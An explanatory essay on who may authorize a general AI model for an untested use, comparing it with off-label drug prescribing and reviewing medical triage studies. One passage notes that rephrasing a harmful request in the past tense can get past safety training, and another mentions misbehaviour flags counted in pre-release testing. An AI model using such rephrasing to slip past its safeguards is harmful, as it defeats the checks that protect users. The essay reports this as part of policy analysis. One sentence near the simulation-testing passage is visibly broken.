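# Who may authorize a general AI model for a use its developer never evaluated

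## What is a use that the developer never evaluated?

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task and was not built for one stated use. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and the same model may draft a tenancy letter, fix a payroll program and answer a question about a rash. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, defines the term by this variety of tasks and contexts.

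A general model's generality comes from its training. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this training with that of older, task-specific systems. The developer of a credit-scoring model starts with a task and a set of past loans with known outcomes, and trains the model to reproduce those outcomes. The developer of a general model trains it to fill in hidden or upcoming words across an enormous body of text. To do that, the model forms an internal representation of language, which also works for tasks that nobody trained it on.

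A developer can release a model without knowing what people will do with it. It will have tested some of the uses they find, but many others will be untested, meaning the developer never evaluated them. Somebody still decides to go ahead with these uses, and it is often unclear who has the right to make that decision.

Three parties could claim the authority to approve such a use. The developer trains a model and releases it or sells access to it, as OpenAI does with its GPT models. The deployer puts the model to work for a particular purpose, as a hospital does when it gives its doctors a chat model for writing discharge letters. The end user operates the model, like the doctor who pastes in the notes. When a person asks ChatGPT about a rash at home, OpenAI is both developer and deployer. Wang and colleagues also describe adapters, who retrain a model for a particular field, and integrators,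 who build it into an application. The patient the letter is about has none of these roles, although a mistake in it would affect the patient first.

### What developers test

Developers publish much of their testing in a "system card", a long document that accompanies a new model. Most of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concerns danger and misbehaviour. OpenAI tested whether Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws (it could, well enough to reach the company's "Critical" threshold), whether users could trick it into giving harmful help, whether it respected restrictions on its actions, and how it responded to people at risk of self-harm. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 is similar, with chapters on cyberattacks, child safety, mental health, political bias and the misuse of AI agents.

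General ability has its own set of tests. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test.

A few professions have benchmarks too, and medicine is the best served. HealthBench and HealthBench Professional consist of realistic health conversations, graded against criteria that physicians wrote. The criteria include whether the model sends people to a doctor when it should, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*. On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' questions, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100, against 60.5 for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had deducted points for long answers, which tend to meet more criteria simply by being long. These are respectable tests, but they grade answers in a conversation. The card's health chapter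 contains the HealthBench results and some simulated conversations about mental health, but no test in which the model ranks a group of patients.

### Why the tests run out

Wang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that developers could close the gap by testing harder. An evaluator can test the credit-scoring model by holding back some of the old loans and checking its predictions against what the borrowers did. This test has an obvious target and inputs within known bounds, and another evaluator can repeat it. A general model has no single task to test, so evaluators measure broad capabilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that are little like what people later ask the model to do. Users then change the model's behaviour through their instructions, and adapters change it by retraining the model.

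Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that a change as small as rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can get past a model's safety training. They conclude that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model will fail. They also note that a developer who delays a release for more tests may lose customers to one who doesn't. Some gaps in testing are therefore unavoidable and others are business decisions, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which is which.

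Developers can widen the net somewhat. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) — or, to give it its proper place, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026)

Evaluators can take the openings of past conversations and let the new model continue them, which tests it in ordinary situations that nobody would have thought to write a test for. This method works least well where the model uses outside tools, because a faithful rerun may mean rebuilding the state of other systems. OpenAI ran a simulation of this kind for Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted roughly half as many serious flags for misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the method covers only uses that people have already tried, because it relies on recorded conversations. Monitoring after release can detect new uses, as *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness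 Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes, but only once they are under way.

The Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* recommends that developers evaluate the uses they intend and the unintended ones they can foresee, and that those who build on the model still evaluate their own specific uses. However, a developer can foresee a use and not test it, which is common in medicine.

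### Degrees of untested use

Untested uses vary widely in how far they are from what the developer evaluated. The most extreme case is a new task, where the developer has evaluated nothing similar. For example, ranking patients is a new task for a model if its developer has only evaluated its conversations.

Another kind of unevaluated use is a tested task in a new setting or population. HIT Consultant (2026), a trade publication, reports that an assistant running on OpenAI's models reduced diagnostic and treatment errors in routine primary care at Penda Health, a group of clinics in Kenya. If a hospital used the same assistant in its emergency department, the supporting study would come from a place with different patients and less urgent complaints. How much of the reduction in errors would carry over is an empirical question.

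The remaining case is a change in how much a person checks the model's output, which is easy to overlook because the task and the patients stay the same. For example, a nurse may at first check every urgency level that a model suggests. Some months later, the nurse checks only one in ten, or the suggestions go into the queue unchecked. Any evidence from the first stage is about the model and the nurse together. Nobody has evaluated the model on its own, and quite possibly nobody noticed that a new use had begun.

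A use is unevaluated because the developer has not checked it, and the model may still turn out to be very good at it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of catastrophic risk, points out that a task new to the user may closely resemble the model's training material, and that success on it does not show that the model will cope with harder cases.

### A hospital and its waiting room

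Suppose a small hospital wants to use a general chat model to rank its emergency patients by urgency, a use the developer never evaluated. The hospital has one emergency department, two triage nurses on a busy night, and no data scientists.

Nurses in many hospitals already sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale based on how sick the patient is and how many resources they will probably need. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) states that a lower number means a more urgent case. The scale does not rank patients within a level. If eight people are at level 3, somebody still has to choose among them, which makes a complete ranking look attractive.

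The developer knows the model but knows nothing about this hospital's patients. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers know the training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal tests, which outsiders often do not. The developer also controls the terms of use and, if it sells access over the internet, can cut a customer off. It can no longer do that if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone can then run a copy.

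The hospital knows its patients, staffing and records, and it controls what information the model receives, who reads the ranking, and whether the project happens. But it lacks evidence. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, concludes that an organization in this position has no evidence base to consult before it deploys. That is slightly too pessimistic for triage, since outside researchers have begun to run tests. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models in simulated triage conversations kept relying on the patient's opening complaint and made poor use of later information. The hospital would still have to find out whether its own model behaves the same way with its own patients.

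It could find out some of this itself. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, had models compare emergency patients two at a time and then built a ranking from the answers. One check looks for circles, in which the model puts patient A before B, B before C, and C before A. If T is the number of circles and T_max the largest number possible, the coefficient of consistency is

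ζ = 1 − T / T_max

A score of 1 means no circles. With 30 patients there are 435 pairs to compare and at most 1,120 circles. The other check repeats the whole procedure and measures how far the two rankings agree using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by all pairs. Among three small open models, the one with the fewest circles was never the one with the most stable rankings, so a hospital that ran only one check could easily choose badly. The models were far weaker than current ones, so the study is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting how a current model would score. Pokharel and colleagues also warn that a judge with a perfectly consistent bias would pass both checks.

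The nurse knows things that never reach the model, such as that the man by the door has gone grey in the last ten minutes. She can act on them only if the hospital lets her overrule the list and leaves her time to do it. The patients may know nothing about the model and have no control over any of this.

### Four questions that people run together

When a hospital manager asks "can we use it for this?", the question has at least four meanings.

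Whether the model can do the task is a matter of evidence, and the checks above bear on it.

The contract between the hospital and the seller determines whether the use is permitted. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists "setting triage or waitlist priority" as a high-risk use. Anthropic allows it if the hospital tells the patient that AI was involved, and if a qualified person reviews the recommendation before anyone acts on it, has the authority to change it and remains responsible for the result. OpenAI's terms rule out tailored advice that requires a license "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. Such permission does not show how well the model ranks patients, and Anthropic adds that its products may not suit every use.

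Whether the law permits the use is a separate question. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that the EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its intended use and predictable misuse, so the same model can be high-risk in one hospital department but not in another. American negligence law requires reasonable conduct, and common practice is only partial evidence of what is reasonable. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. A hospital probably could not defend its ranking tool just by showing that neighbouring hospitals had bought the same one.

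Here, to authorize a use is to decide that it may go ahead, with the standing to impose its risk. If the model ranks patients well, the contract allows the use and no statute forbids it, but a clerk in the billing office switches it on one evening because the queue looks long, something has still gone wrong. The clerk had no standing to make that decision, and a good outcome would not change that.

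### What standing could rest on

The clerk's case suggests that standing to authorize a use needs a basis, and knowledge of the risk is an obvious candidate. A person who cannot say what might go wrong, or how often, is guessing about a risk to someone else's health. In the hospital's case, the developer has part of this knowledge and the hospital has another part. Developers could fill some of the gaps by disclosing more, and hospitals by testing. But knowledge cannot be enough by itself. The researchers who studied triage may well understand the model's failures better than anyone at the hospital, yet they have no right to decide how the waiting room is run.

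Accountability for the outcome is another ground for authority to approve a use. People who will have to answer for a bad result have a reason to take care, and anyone injured can seek redress from them. This favours the hospital over the developer, at least where the developer's contract passes responsibility on. But a nurse who must sign off on a new ranking every few minutes is accountable without having time to check each one. Bengio and colleagues also point out that when several companies are involved, it may be hard to trace a harm to anyone's particular choice.

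The third ground is the consent of the people exposed. In ordinary care, a patient can accept a risk that nobody could rightly impose on them. This is much harder in triage, where some patients are unconscious and most are frightened. Moving one patient up the ranking also moves another down, and no patient can consent on another's behalf. Anthropic's condition that the hospital tell patients about the AI is worth having, but it falls well short of asking for their consent. For consent to play any part here, it would have to come through a body that can speak for patients in general, and a small hospital may not have one.

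Medicine has a familiar case in which one person can meet all three grounds. A doctor who prescribes an approved drug for a purpose its approval does not cover is trained, knows the patient, is accountable for the decision and can ask for the patient's consent in the same conversation. In the waiting-room case, the hospital has most of the accountability, some of the knowledge and very little of the consent.

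## Why may a doctor prescribe a drug for a use its maker may not advertise?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell and what they may claim for them, while the states decide who may practise medicine. If the FDA has approved a drug only for epilepsy, the company that makes it breaks federal law by advertising it for back pain, but a doctor can usually prescribe it for back pain legally.

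Such a prescription is called off-label because it departs from the label, the text the FDA approves together with the drug. Most off-label prescriptions are for a disease the label does not mention, but prescribing a different dose or a different way of giving the drug also counts.

### From approval to prescription

The maker picks a disease and a group of patients, tests the drug in those patients and sends the results to the FDA, whose reviewers judge whether the drug is safe and effective for that use. ECRI, a nonprofit that advises hospitals on patient safety, points out that the review covers only the uses the maker put forward. If the epilepsy company never asks about back pain, nobody at the FDA considers it. A doctor who finds nothing about back pain on the label therefore learns very little, because the drug may have failed in such patients or nobody may have tried it.

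The FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers* (2025) gives the reasons for approving products one use at a time. Evidence that a product works for one use does not guarantee that it works for another. If the agency only punished makers afterwards, some patients would already have suffered. Even a drug that is harmless in itself can hurt a patient who takes it in place of one that works.

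Once the epilepsy drug is on the market, a doctor can examine a patient, decide that the drug is worth trying and prescribe it. The FDA does not see the prescription and has no general power to forbid it. Congress has made exceptions by limiting human growth hormone to particular approved purposes and regulating addictive drugs under a separate law.

In 1997, Congress put the doctor's freedom into law for medical devices, which range from contact lenses to some AI software. Under section 396 of title 21, in the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), nothing in the federal drug and device statute may "limit or interfere with" a practitioner's authority to use any legally marketed device for any condition, provided the practitioner has a genuine professional relationship with the patient. The section preserves the FDA's power to restrict how companies sell and label devices, and it does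 not change the ban on promoting unapproved uses.

Section 396 does not mention drugs, so doctors' freedom to prescribe them off-label rests on the lack of any general federal power over prescribing and on courts' long acceptance of the practice. Bexis (2021) quotes a federal appeals court that called off-label prescribing "a professional judgment for the healthcare provider to make". Bexis is the pen name of James Beck, who writes on product liability from the industry's side.

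### How an advertisement changes the legal status of a pill

The FDA polices advertising mainly through a product's intended use. A company may not ship a product that it intends for an unapproved use, even if the FDA has approved the same product for another use. The maker of the epilepsy pill may sell it for epilepsy, but if it sells the pill for back pain, the law treats the pill as a product that has never been reviewed.

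Two almost identical regulations set out how to establish what use a maker intends for its product: 21 CFR 201.128 for drugs and 21 CFR 801.4 for devices. In the device version, the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the test is the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the labelling. Labels, advertisements, a sales representative's remarks, the product's design and the way the company distributes it can all show that intent. Leaving back pain off the label therefore does not protect a company whose representative suggests the product for it.

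Makers usually know how doctors use their products. If that knowledge proved intent, a company would be breaking the law as soon as it learned that doctors were prescribing its epilepsy drug for back pain. The FDA amended both regulations in 2021 so that a firm's knowledge of off-label prescribing does not, by itself, show that the firm intends that use.

Some commenters wanted the FDA to go further and count only promotional claims as evidence of intended use. The FDA refused (Federal Register, 2021), citing four dissenting Supreme Court justices who had observed that Congress wrote "intended" and not "claimed". The majority had left the question open. A company's knowledge that doctors prescribe its drug for an unapproved use may still prove intent when combined with other conduct, and its lawyers have to guess how much other conduct would be enough.

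Intended use can also change after a product leaves the factory. A distributor who sells a device for a purpose its maker did not intend must supply adequate labelling for that purpose.

### The bone screws

The Supreme Court gave off-label use its best-known endorsement in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), although the facts of the case reflect poorly on the system. AcroMed made plates and screws for spinal surgery. The FDA rejected an application the company filed in 1984 and another it filed in September 1985, finding the second time that the device posed risks that other spinal devices did not. In December 1985 AcroMed and its consultant, the Buckman Company, split the device into its parts, renamed them, and applied to sell them for use in the long bones of the arms and legs. The FDA cleared them for that purpose two months later.

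Surgeons put the screws into spines, and about 2,300 lawsuits over the devices followed. Patients claimed that Buckman had lied to the FDA about the intended use, and that the screws would not have reached them without the lie. The Court held that federal law blocked the claim because punishing fraud on the FDA is the FDA's responsibility. It did not decide whether Buckman had lied.

The Court worried that companies facing such suits in fifty states might not seek clearance for devices with useful off-label purposes. It also described off-label use as an "accepted and necessary corollary" of the FDA's task of regulating products without directly interfering in medicine. Justice Stevens agreed with the outcome but objected that the reasoning could leave people without a remedy even where the FDA itself had found fraud.

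AcroMed's route to market helps explain the ban on advertising. If one approval allowed a company to promote every use, the company would seek approval for whichever use was easiest to prove and sell the product for the rest. The ban makes this strategy less profitable, but the bone screws suggest that the ban doesn't always prevent it.

### What a maker may tell a doctor

A total ban on communication would also have a drawback, since the maker often knows more than anyone about how its product performs. Under the FDA's January 2025 guidance, a company may send doctors journal articles, clinical guidelines, textbooks and material from digital reference services about an unapproved use, provided that the studies are scientifically sound and the doctor gets enough information to judge their weaknesses. Baird (2025), who writes for the same industry-side legal blog as Beck, says the company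 must enclose with them the current label and the relevant warnings, and must state that the FDA has not approved the use and that nobody has established its safety and effectiveness.

If a company follows the guidance, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication, on its own, as evidence of a new intended use. A company may add its own summary of an article, but under tighter conditions, because the summary, unlike the article, involved no independent editor. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA issued it with a notice that it was not yet for implementation because the White House budget office still had to review its information-collection requirements.

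Baird and Beck doubt that the FDA has the authority for much of this. They argue that the First Amendment protects truthful speech about off-label use, and that the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, which ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of statutes, leaves the rules open to challenge. Their argument is strongest where an off-label use has become the standard treatment and the company wants to distribute a good study of it. It seems weaker for a sales campaign, where every sentence may be true but the doctor sees only the studies that help the company. The FDA also worries that companies will have less reason to pay for the trials approval requires if they can promote a use without approval.

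### Can the FDA forbid a single use?

The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts treats people with severe mental disabilities, some of whom injure themselves badly enough to cause blindness or brain damage. It gives about a fifth of its patients electric shocks to the skin to stop this behaviour, using a device it makes itself, and is the only facility in the country to do so. In March 2020 the FDA banned shock devices intended to treat self-injury or aggression, citing risks that included burns, tissue damage and post-traumatic stress, but left them legal for other purposes such as giving up smoking. It had grounds for treating the uses differently, since a smoker typically controls the device and can stop when it hurts too much, while a patient at the Center often doesn't control it and may be unable to tell anyone what is wrong.

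The Center and patients' families sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them two to one in *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021). The majority relied on section 396, which protects the use of any "legally marketed" device. Companies could still sell shock devices to treat smoking, so the devices remained legally marketed and doctors could use them for any condition, including self-injury. The FDA argued that since it could ban the device altogether, it could also take the smaller step of banning one use. The majority answered that a larger power does not always include a smaller one, and that section 396 prevented the FDA from banning a single use.

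The judges also relied on the division between federal and state power. Choosing a treatment is central to the practice of medicine, which the states regulate, and they wanted an explicit statement from Congress before they would let a federal agency regulate that choice. Massachusetts already regulated the Center's treatment, requiring several practitioners to certify it, peer review and human rights committees to approve it, and a state court to find it appropriate.

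Chief Judge Srinivasan, dissenting, saw no reason for Congress to make the FDA choose between banning a device's good use and tolerating a dangerous one. He pointed out that the agency already regulates devices use by use. Cranial stimulators, which pass a weak current through the head, are subject to moderate controls when used to treat insomnia or anxiety, but to the strictest category of review when used to treat depression. On his reading, a device could be legally marketed to help people quit smoking but not to treat self-injury.

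This was the first time the FDA had banned a device for only one use, and the first time anyone had challenged a device ban in court, according to FDLI's *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2022). Disability Scoop's *Court Won’t Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities* (2021) reported that the full appeals court declined to rehear the case.

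Congress then sided with the FDA. Since December 2022, under the U.S. Code's *Banned devices*, the agency may ban a device for "one or more intended uses", and a device under such a ban is not legally marketed for those uses. FDA Law Blog's *Doctoring the Law* (2022), from a law firm that had represented the Center, objected that Congress was allowing the FDA to regulate the practice of medicine. The objection has some merit, since the agency can now stop doctors from using a device for one treatment while leaving it on sale. But the FDA must first find an unreasonable and substantial risk that better labelling would not correct, and write a regulation for each ban. Until then, doctors may still use the device for that treatment.

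The amendment does not settle whose intention counts. The Center makes its own devices, so its intentions are clear. But if a doctor buys a shock device that its maker sells only to smokers and uses it on a patient who bites himself, whether a ban would apply to the doctor may depend on whether the maker's intention or the doctor's counts.

The FDA has rarely used its power to ban medical devices. Its *Medical Device Bans* lists only two completed bans still in force, on prosthetic hair fibres and powdered medical gloves. In March 2024 it proposed a new ban on shock devices, which it estimated were in the treatment plans of about 50 people, according to RAPS's *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices*. An FDA agenda scheduled a final rule for May 2026, according to Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026), but the FDA did not issue one that month.

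### How often doctors prescribe off-label, and what happens to patients

Off-label prescribing is routine. In one study from a 2012 review cited by ECRI, nearly 80% of children leaving children's hospitals had been prescribed at least one drug off-label. The review also reports that 36% of medication orders in an intensive care unit and 47% of prescriptions in a headache practice were off-label. These figures can't be used to rank the settings, because the first counts patients, who may each take several drugs, and the others count individual orders or prescriptions.

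In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) used a 2001 national survey in which American doctors recorded each drug along with the diagnosis. They checked 160 common drugs against the approved uses and the published research. About 21% of uses were off-label, and 73% of those, or about 15% of all uses in the sample, had little or no scientific support. Gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, had the highest off-label share of any single drug, at 83%. In many cases nobody had done a good study, so little support does not mean that the drug failed.

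Medical records often omit why a patient was prescribed a drug, which makes it hard to study whether patients taking drugs off-label come to more harm. In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*, Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016) used electronic records from Quebec clinics that did include the reason, following 46,021 patients through 151,305 new prescriptions. Patients taking drugs off-label had 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 person-months, against 12.5 for those taking drugs as labelled, or about one extra event for every 1,400 months of treatment. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the off-label rate was 44% higher.

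The study also split off-label uses by the strength of the evidence for them. Where the evidence was weak, the adjusted rate of harm was 54% higher than for labelled use. Where it was strong, the rate was 10% higher, with a margin of error from 12% lower to 37% higher, so there may have been no difference. The danger seems to come mainly from weak evidence and much less from the missing approval. However, this was not an experiment, and doctors may turn to poorly supported drugs for the patients who are hardest to treat. The study counted harms but not benefits, so it cannot show whether those patients were worse off overall.

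Hospitals can end up using a drug mostly for unapproved purposes. One drug is approved for bleeding in people with haemophilia, but a study described by ECRI found that hospitals used it for that purpose only 3% of the time. Other uses included severe bleeding after injuries and bleeding inside the skull. The researchers found no evidence that the drug prevented deaths in these other uses, and in some of them it increased harms such as blood clots.

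### The case for the arrangement and the case against

Supporters of off-label prescribing argue that some patients cannot wait for approval, which takes years. The FDA notes that off-label use may be most common when no proven treatment exists or the patient has tried every approved one. Researchers seldom study some groups, such as children and pregnant women, and some diseases are so rare that trials are difficult to run. Approval is also based on results across a trial population, and a doctor's patient may be older or sicker than the people in the trial. Some off-label uses, such as older antidepressants for nerve pain, have become the standard of care.

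The objection is that this arrangement reduces the incentive to find out whether a use works. Bexis (2026), in *Off-Label Notes*, gives an example that supports both sides. Juvenile dermatomyositis is a sometimes crippling autoimmune disease that affects about three children in a million. Doctors have treated it for more than 20 years with methotrexate, an old generic drug, and a 2005 study suggested that combining methotrexate with quickly reduced steroids may work as well as long steroid treatment. The children have benefited from their doctors' freedom to prescribe it, but the use is still not on the label because the disease is rare and generic manufacturers are not equipped to run the trials.

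A company can also have little incentive to run a trial of a profitable drug. If doctors already prescribe it for back pain, the trial might only support sales the company would have anyway, or it might show that the drug does not work.

In May 2026 the FDA asked the public to name approved drugs that have good evidence for a new use but no company interested in applying for its approval. It preferred uses that involve the same form of the drug and a similar safety record. The request could help get methotrexate's long-standing use onto the label. It offers less to patients whose treatments have never had a proper trial, although the agency also asked about drugs with only preliminary evidence.

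Insurers supply some of the scrutiny that the FDA does not. ECRI notes that Medicare consults recognised reference works when deciding whether to pay for an off-label cancer drug. It also describes a private insurer that pays only if approved or recommended treatments have failed and scientific evidence supports the alternative. This check works best for expensive drugs, since few insurers will argue over a cheap generic.

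### What the doctor's authority rests on

The first condition is that the drug has already been approved for at least one use. Section 396 protects only legally marketed devices, and a doctor who prescribes an approved drug for a new use already knows a good deal about its doses and side effects. Beck reports a Maryland case from May 2026 in which a family argued that a hospital should have used a drug that Europe and Japan had approved but the FDA had not then approved for any use. The family lost because their expert did not offer adequate evidence that good practice required the drug. Approval is only a partial safeguard, because a drug that is safe for adults with one disease may not be safe for children with another.

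The arrangement also assumes that a trained, licensed person will notice when a use lacks good evidence. But doctors often don't know whether the FDA has approved a use, and they can't weigh a lack of approval they don't know about. ECRI cites a 2009 survey in which primary care doctors and psychiatrists judged correctly whether the FDA had approved a drug for a given use only 55% of the time, and 60% of the time for drugs they had prescribed in the past year. In one case, 41% believed that the FDA had approved a use when the drug carried the agency's most serious type of warning about it.

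The doctor also owes the patient a duty that includes obtaining informed consent. In most states, she does not have to tell the patient that the use is off-label. Maryland's highest court reasoned that a drug's regulatory status gives no information about the treatment. In a 2006 poll, about half of American adults thought that doctors could prescribe drugs only for labelled uses, so many patients probably agree to off-label treatment without knowing that it is off-label.

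Courts are much stricter about whether doctors disclose alternatives and conflicts of interest. A Delaware surgeon used a catheter off-label to treat a patient's rib-fracture pain, and it slipped and damaged an organ. He had not told the patient about the usual treatments, or that the catheter's manufacturer was paying him. The state's supreme court upheld a $5.5 million award in 2014. The hospital was also liable, in part because it had never looked into the payments.

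A doctor is not negligent merely because she prescribed a drug off-label, but she may have to defend the choice in a malpractice suit. A court may treat the label as the full list of uses for which the drug is considered safe, and she will then need an expert to testify that a competent doctor could have made the same choice.

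## How much do tests in one use tell us about another?

When a doctor prescribes an epilepsy drug for back pain, the usual doses and common side effects from the epilepsy trials mostly carry over, even if the benefit doesn't. A hospital that wants a chat model to rank the patients in its waiting room would like to rely on the developer's published tests in the same way. How well those tests apply to the new use affects how risky that use is and who is in a position to assess the risk.

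### Good answers and poor results

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 1,298 British adults were asked to imagine having a health problem at home, such as a persistent headache. Each participant had to choose a level of care, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors wrote the ten cases and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

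Three groups of participants could each chat with one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024.

Given the full text of the cases, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

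Some of the loss happened before the model answered. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the first message left out important information, which the person later supplied in only seven of those cases. More was lost afterwards. A relevant condition came up in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but the models typically mentioned about two conditions, and only a third of their suggestions were right. Participants were barely better than chance at picking out the right ones. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

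Doctors are trained to deal with the first of these problems by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic outpatient study in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. A model tested on a complete written case doesn't have to take the history itself.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the failure. They scored the models on medical licensing exam questions covering the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. They then had a model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores on particular cases had no relationship to real people's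 scores. Replaying recorded conversations, as OpenAI does, avoids part of this problem because real people wrote the openings, but those people can't react to the new model's answers.

The participants were not ill or frightened, and the cases were common conditions, so the results might differ for real patients. The models are also several generations old.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

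Newer models may well ask better questions, which would help with the missing information. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether higher test scores would lead to better results for users. Two other studies from 2026 used newer systems but had no human users, so they can't settle this. They do show how much a score can depend on how researchers ask the question.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested the health version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They ran 60 written cases in 16 variations each and reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. For example, it advised patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two.

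Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 52% came from only four of the cases, each in 16 variations. The test had also required the model to choose one of four letters and forbidden it to ask questions. On an asthma case of their own, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to give a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count rose from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

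Free answers are not always the fairer test. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the original 60 cases through six models, the earlier result reversed. With the same naturally worded messages, the models scored 84.4% when they had to choose a letter and 78.7% when they answered freely. On the four emergency cases, half of the free answers were scored as too relaxed, though all of those told the patient to get care the same day. Some of the apparent error came from converting a paragraph of advice into a point on a four-step scale.

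An alarming score from one use is therefore no better a guide to another use than a reassuring one. Before relying on either, the hospital with the waiting room would have to check what the model had to produce in the test.

### A clinic group that tested its own tool

Penda Health, the group of Kenyan clinics discussed earlier, tested a model where it meant to use it. Its tool, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o. It read clinicians' notes during visits and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to look at a red signal before going on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Nairobi clinics. At each one, Penda had randomly given the tool to about half of the clinicians. Independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits.

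Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, avoiding about one treatment error every 14 visits. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

These figures come from after Penda had spent months adapting the tool. Its staff wrote Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own protocols into the model's instructions. They had first planned to run the model when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change, so they moved the check earlier. They relaxed the alerts for incomplete histories because they went off too often. They also watched clinicians at work, found that the system was too slow to be useful, and rebuilt it to answer in under three seconds on average.

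In the first month, when clinicians had training but no coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4% and diagnostic errors by 6%, and both changes could have been due to chance. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic and told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share left unresolved fell from 35–40% of visits to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. The engineers were also improving the tool during the first month, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching from that of better software. Either way, a large part of the benefit seems to have come from work that only Penda could do.

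In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether patients got better with an almost identical tool, in a randomized trial of 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with the same unresolved problem, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher.

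The trial could not reliably detect a reduction in treatment failures smaller than half, so a modest benefit remains possible. Reviewers rated the clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool. But reviewers in both studies worked from written records, and in the 2025 study clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

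Even Penda's results are hard to apply to other clinics. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more at clinics with lower standards, since Penda already had regular audits and feedback. But it might help less there, because those clinics would lack the people who made it work at Penda.

### Epic's sepsis score

The best-known case of a vendor's performance figures not holding up on a hospital's own patients involved a model much simpler than a general AI model. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, offered a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic had built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

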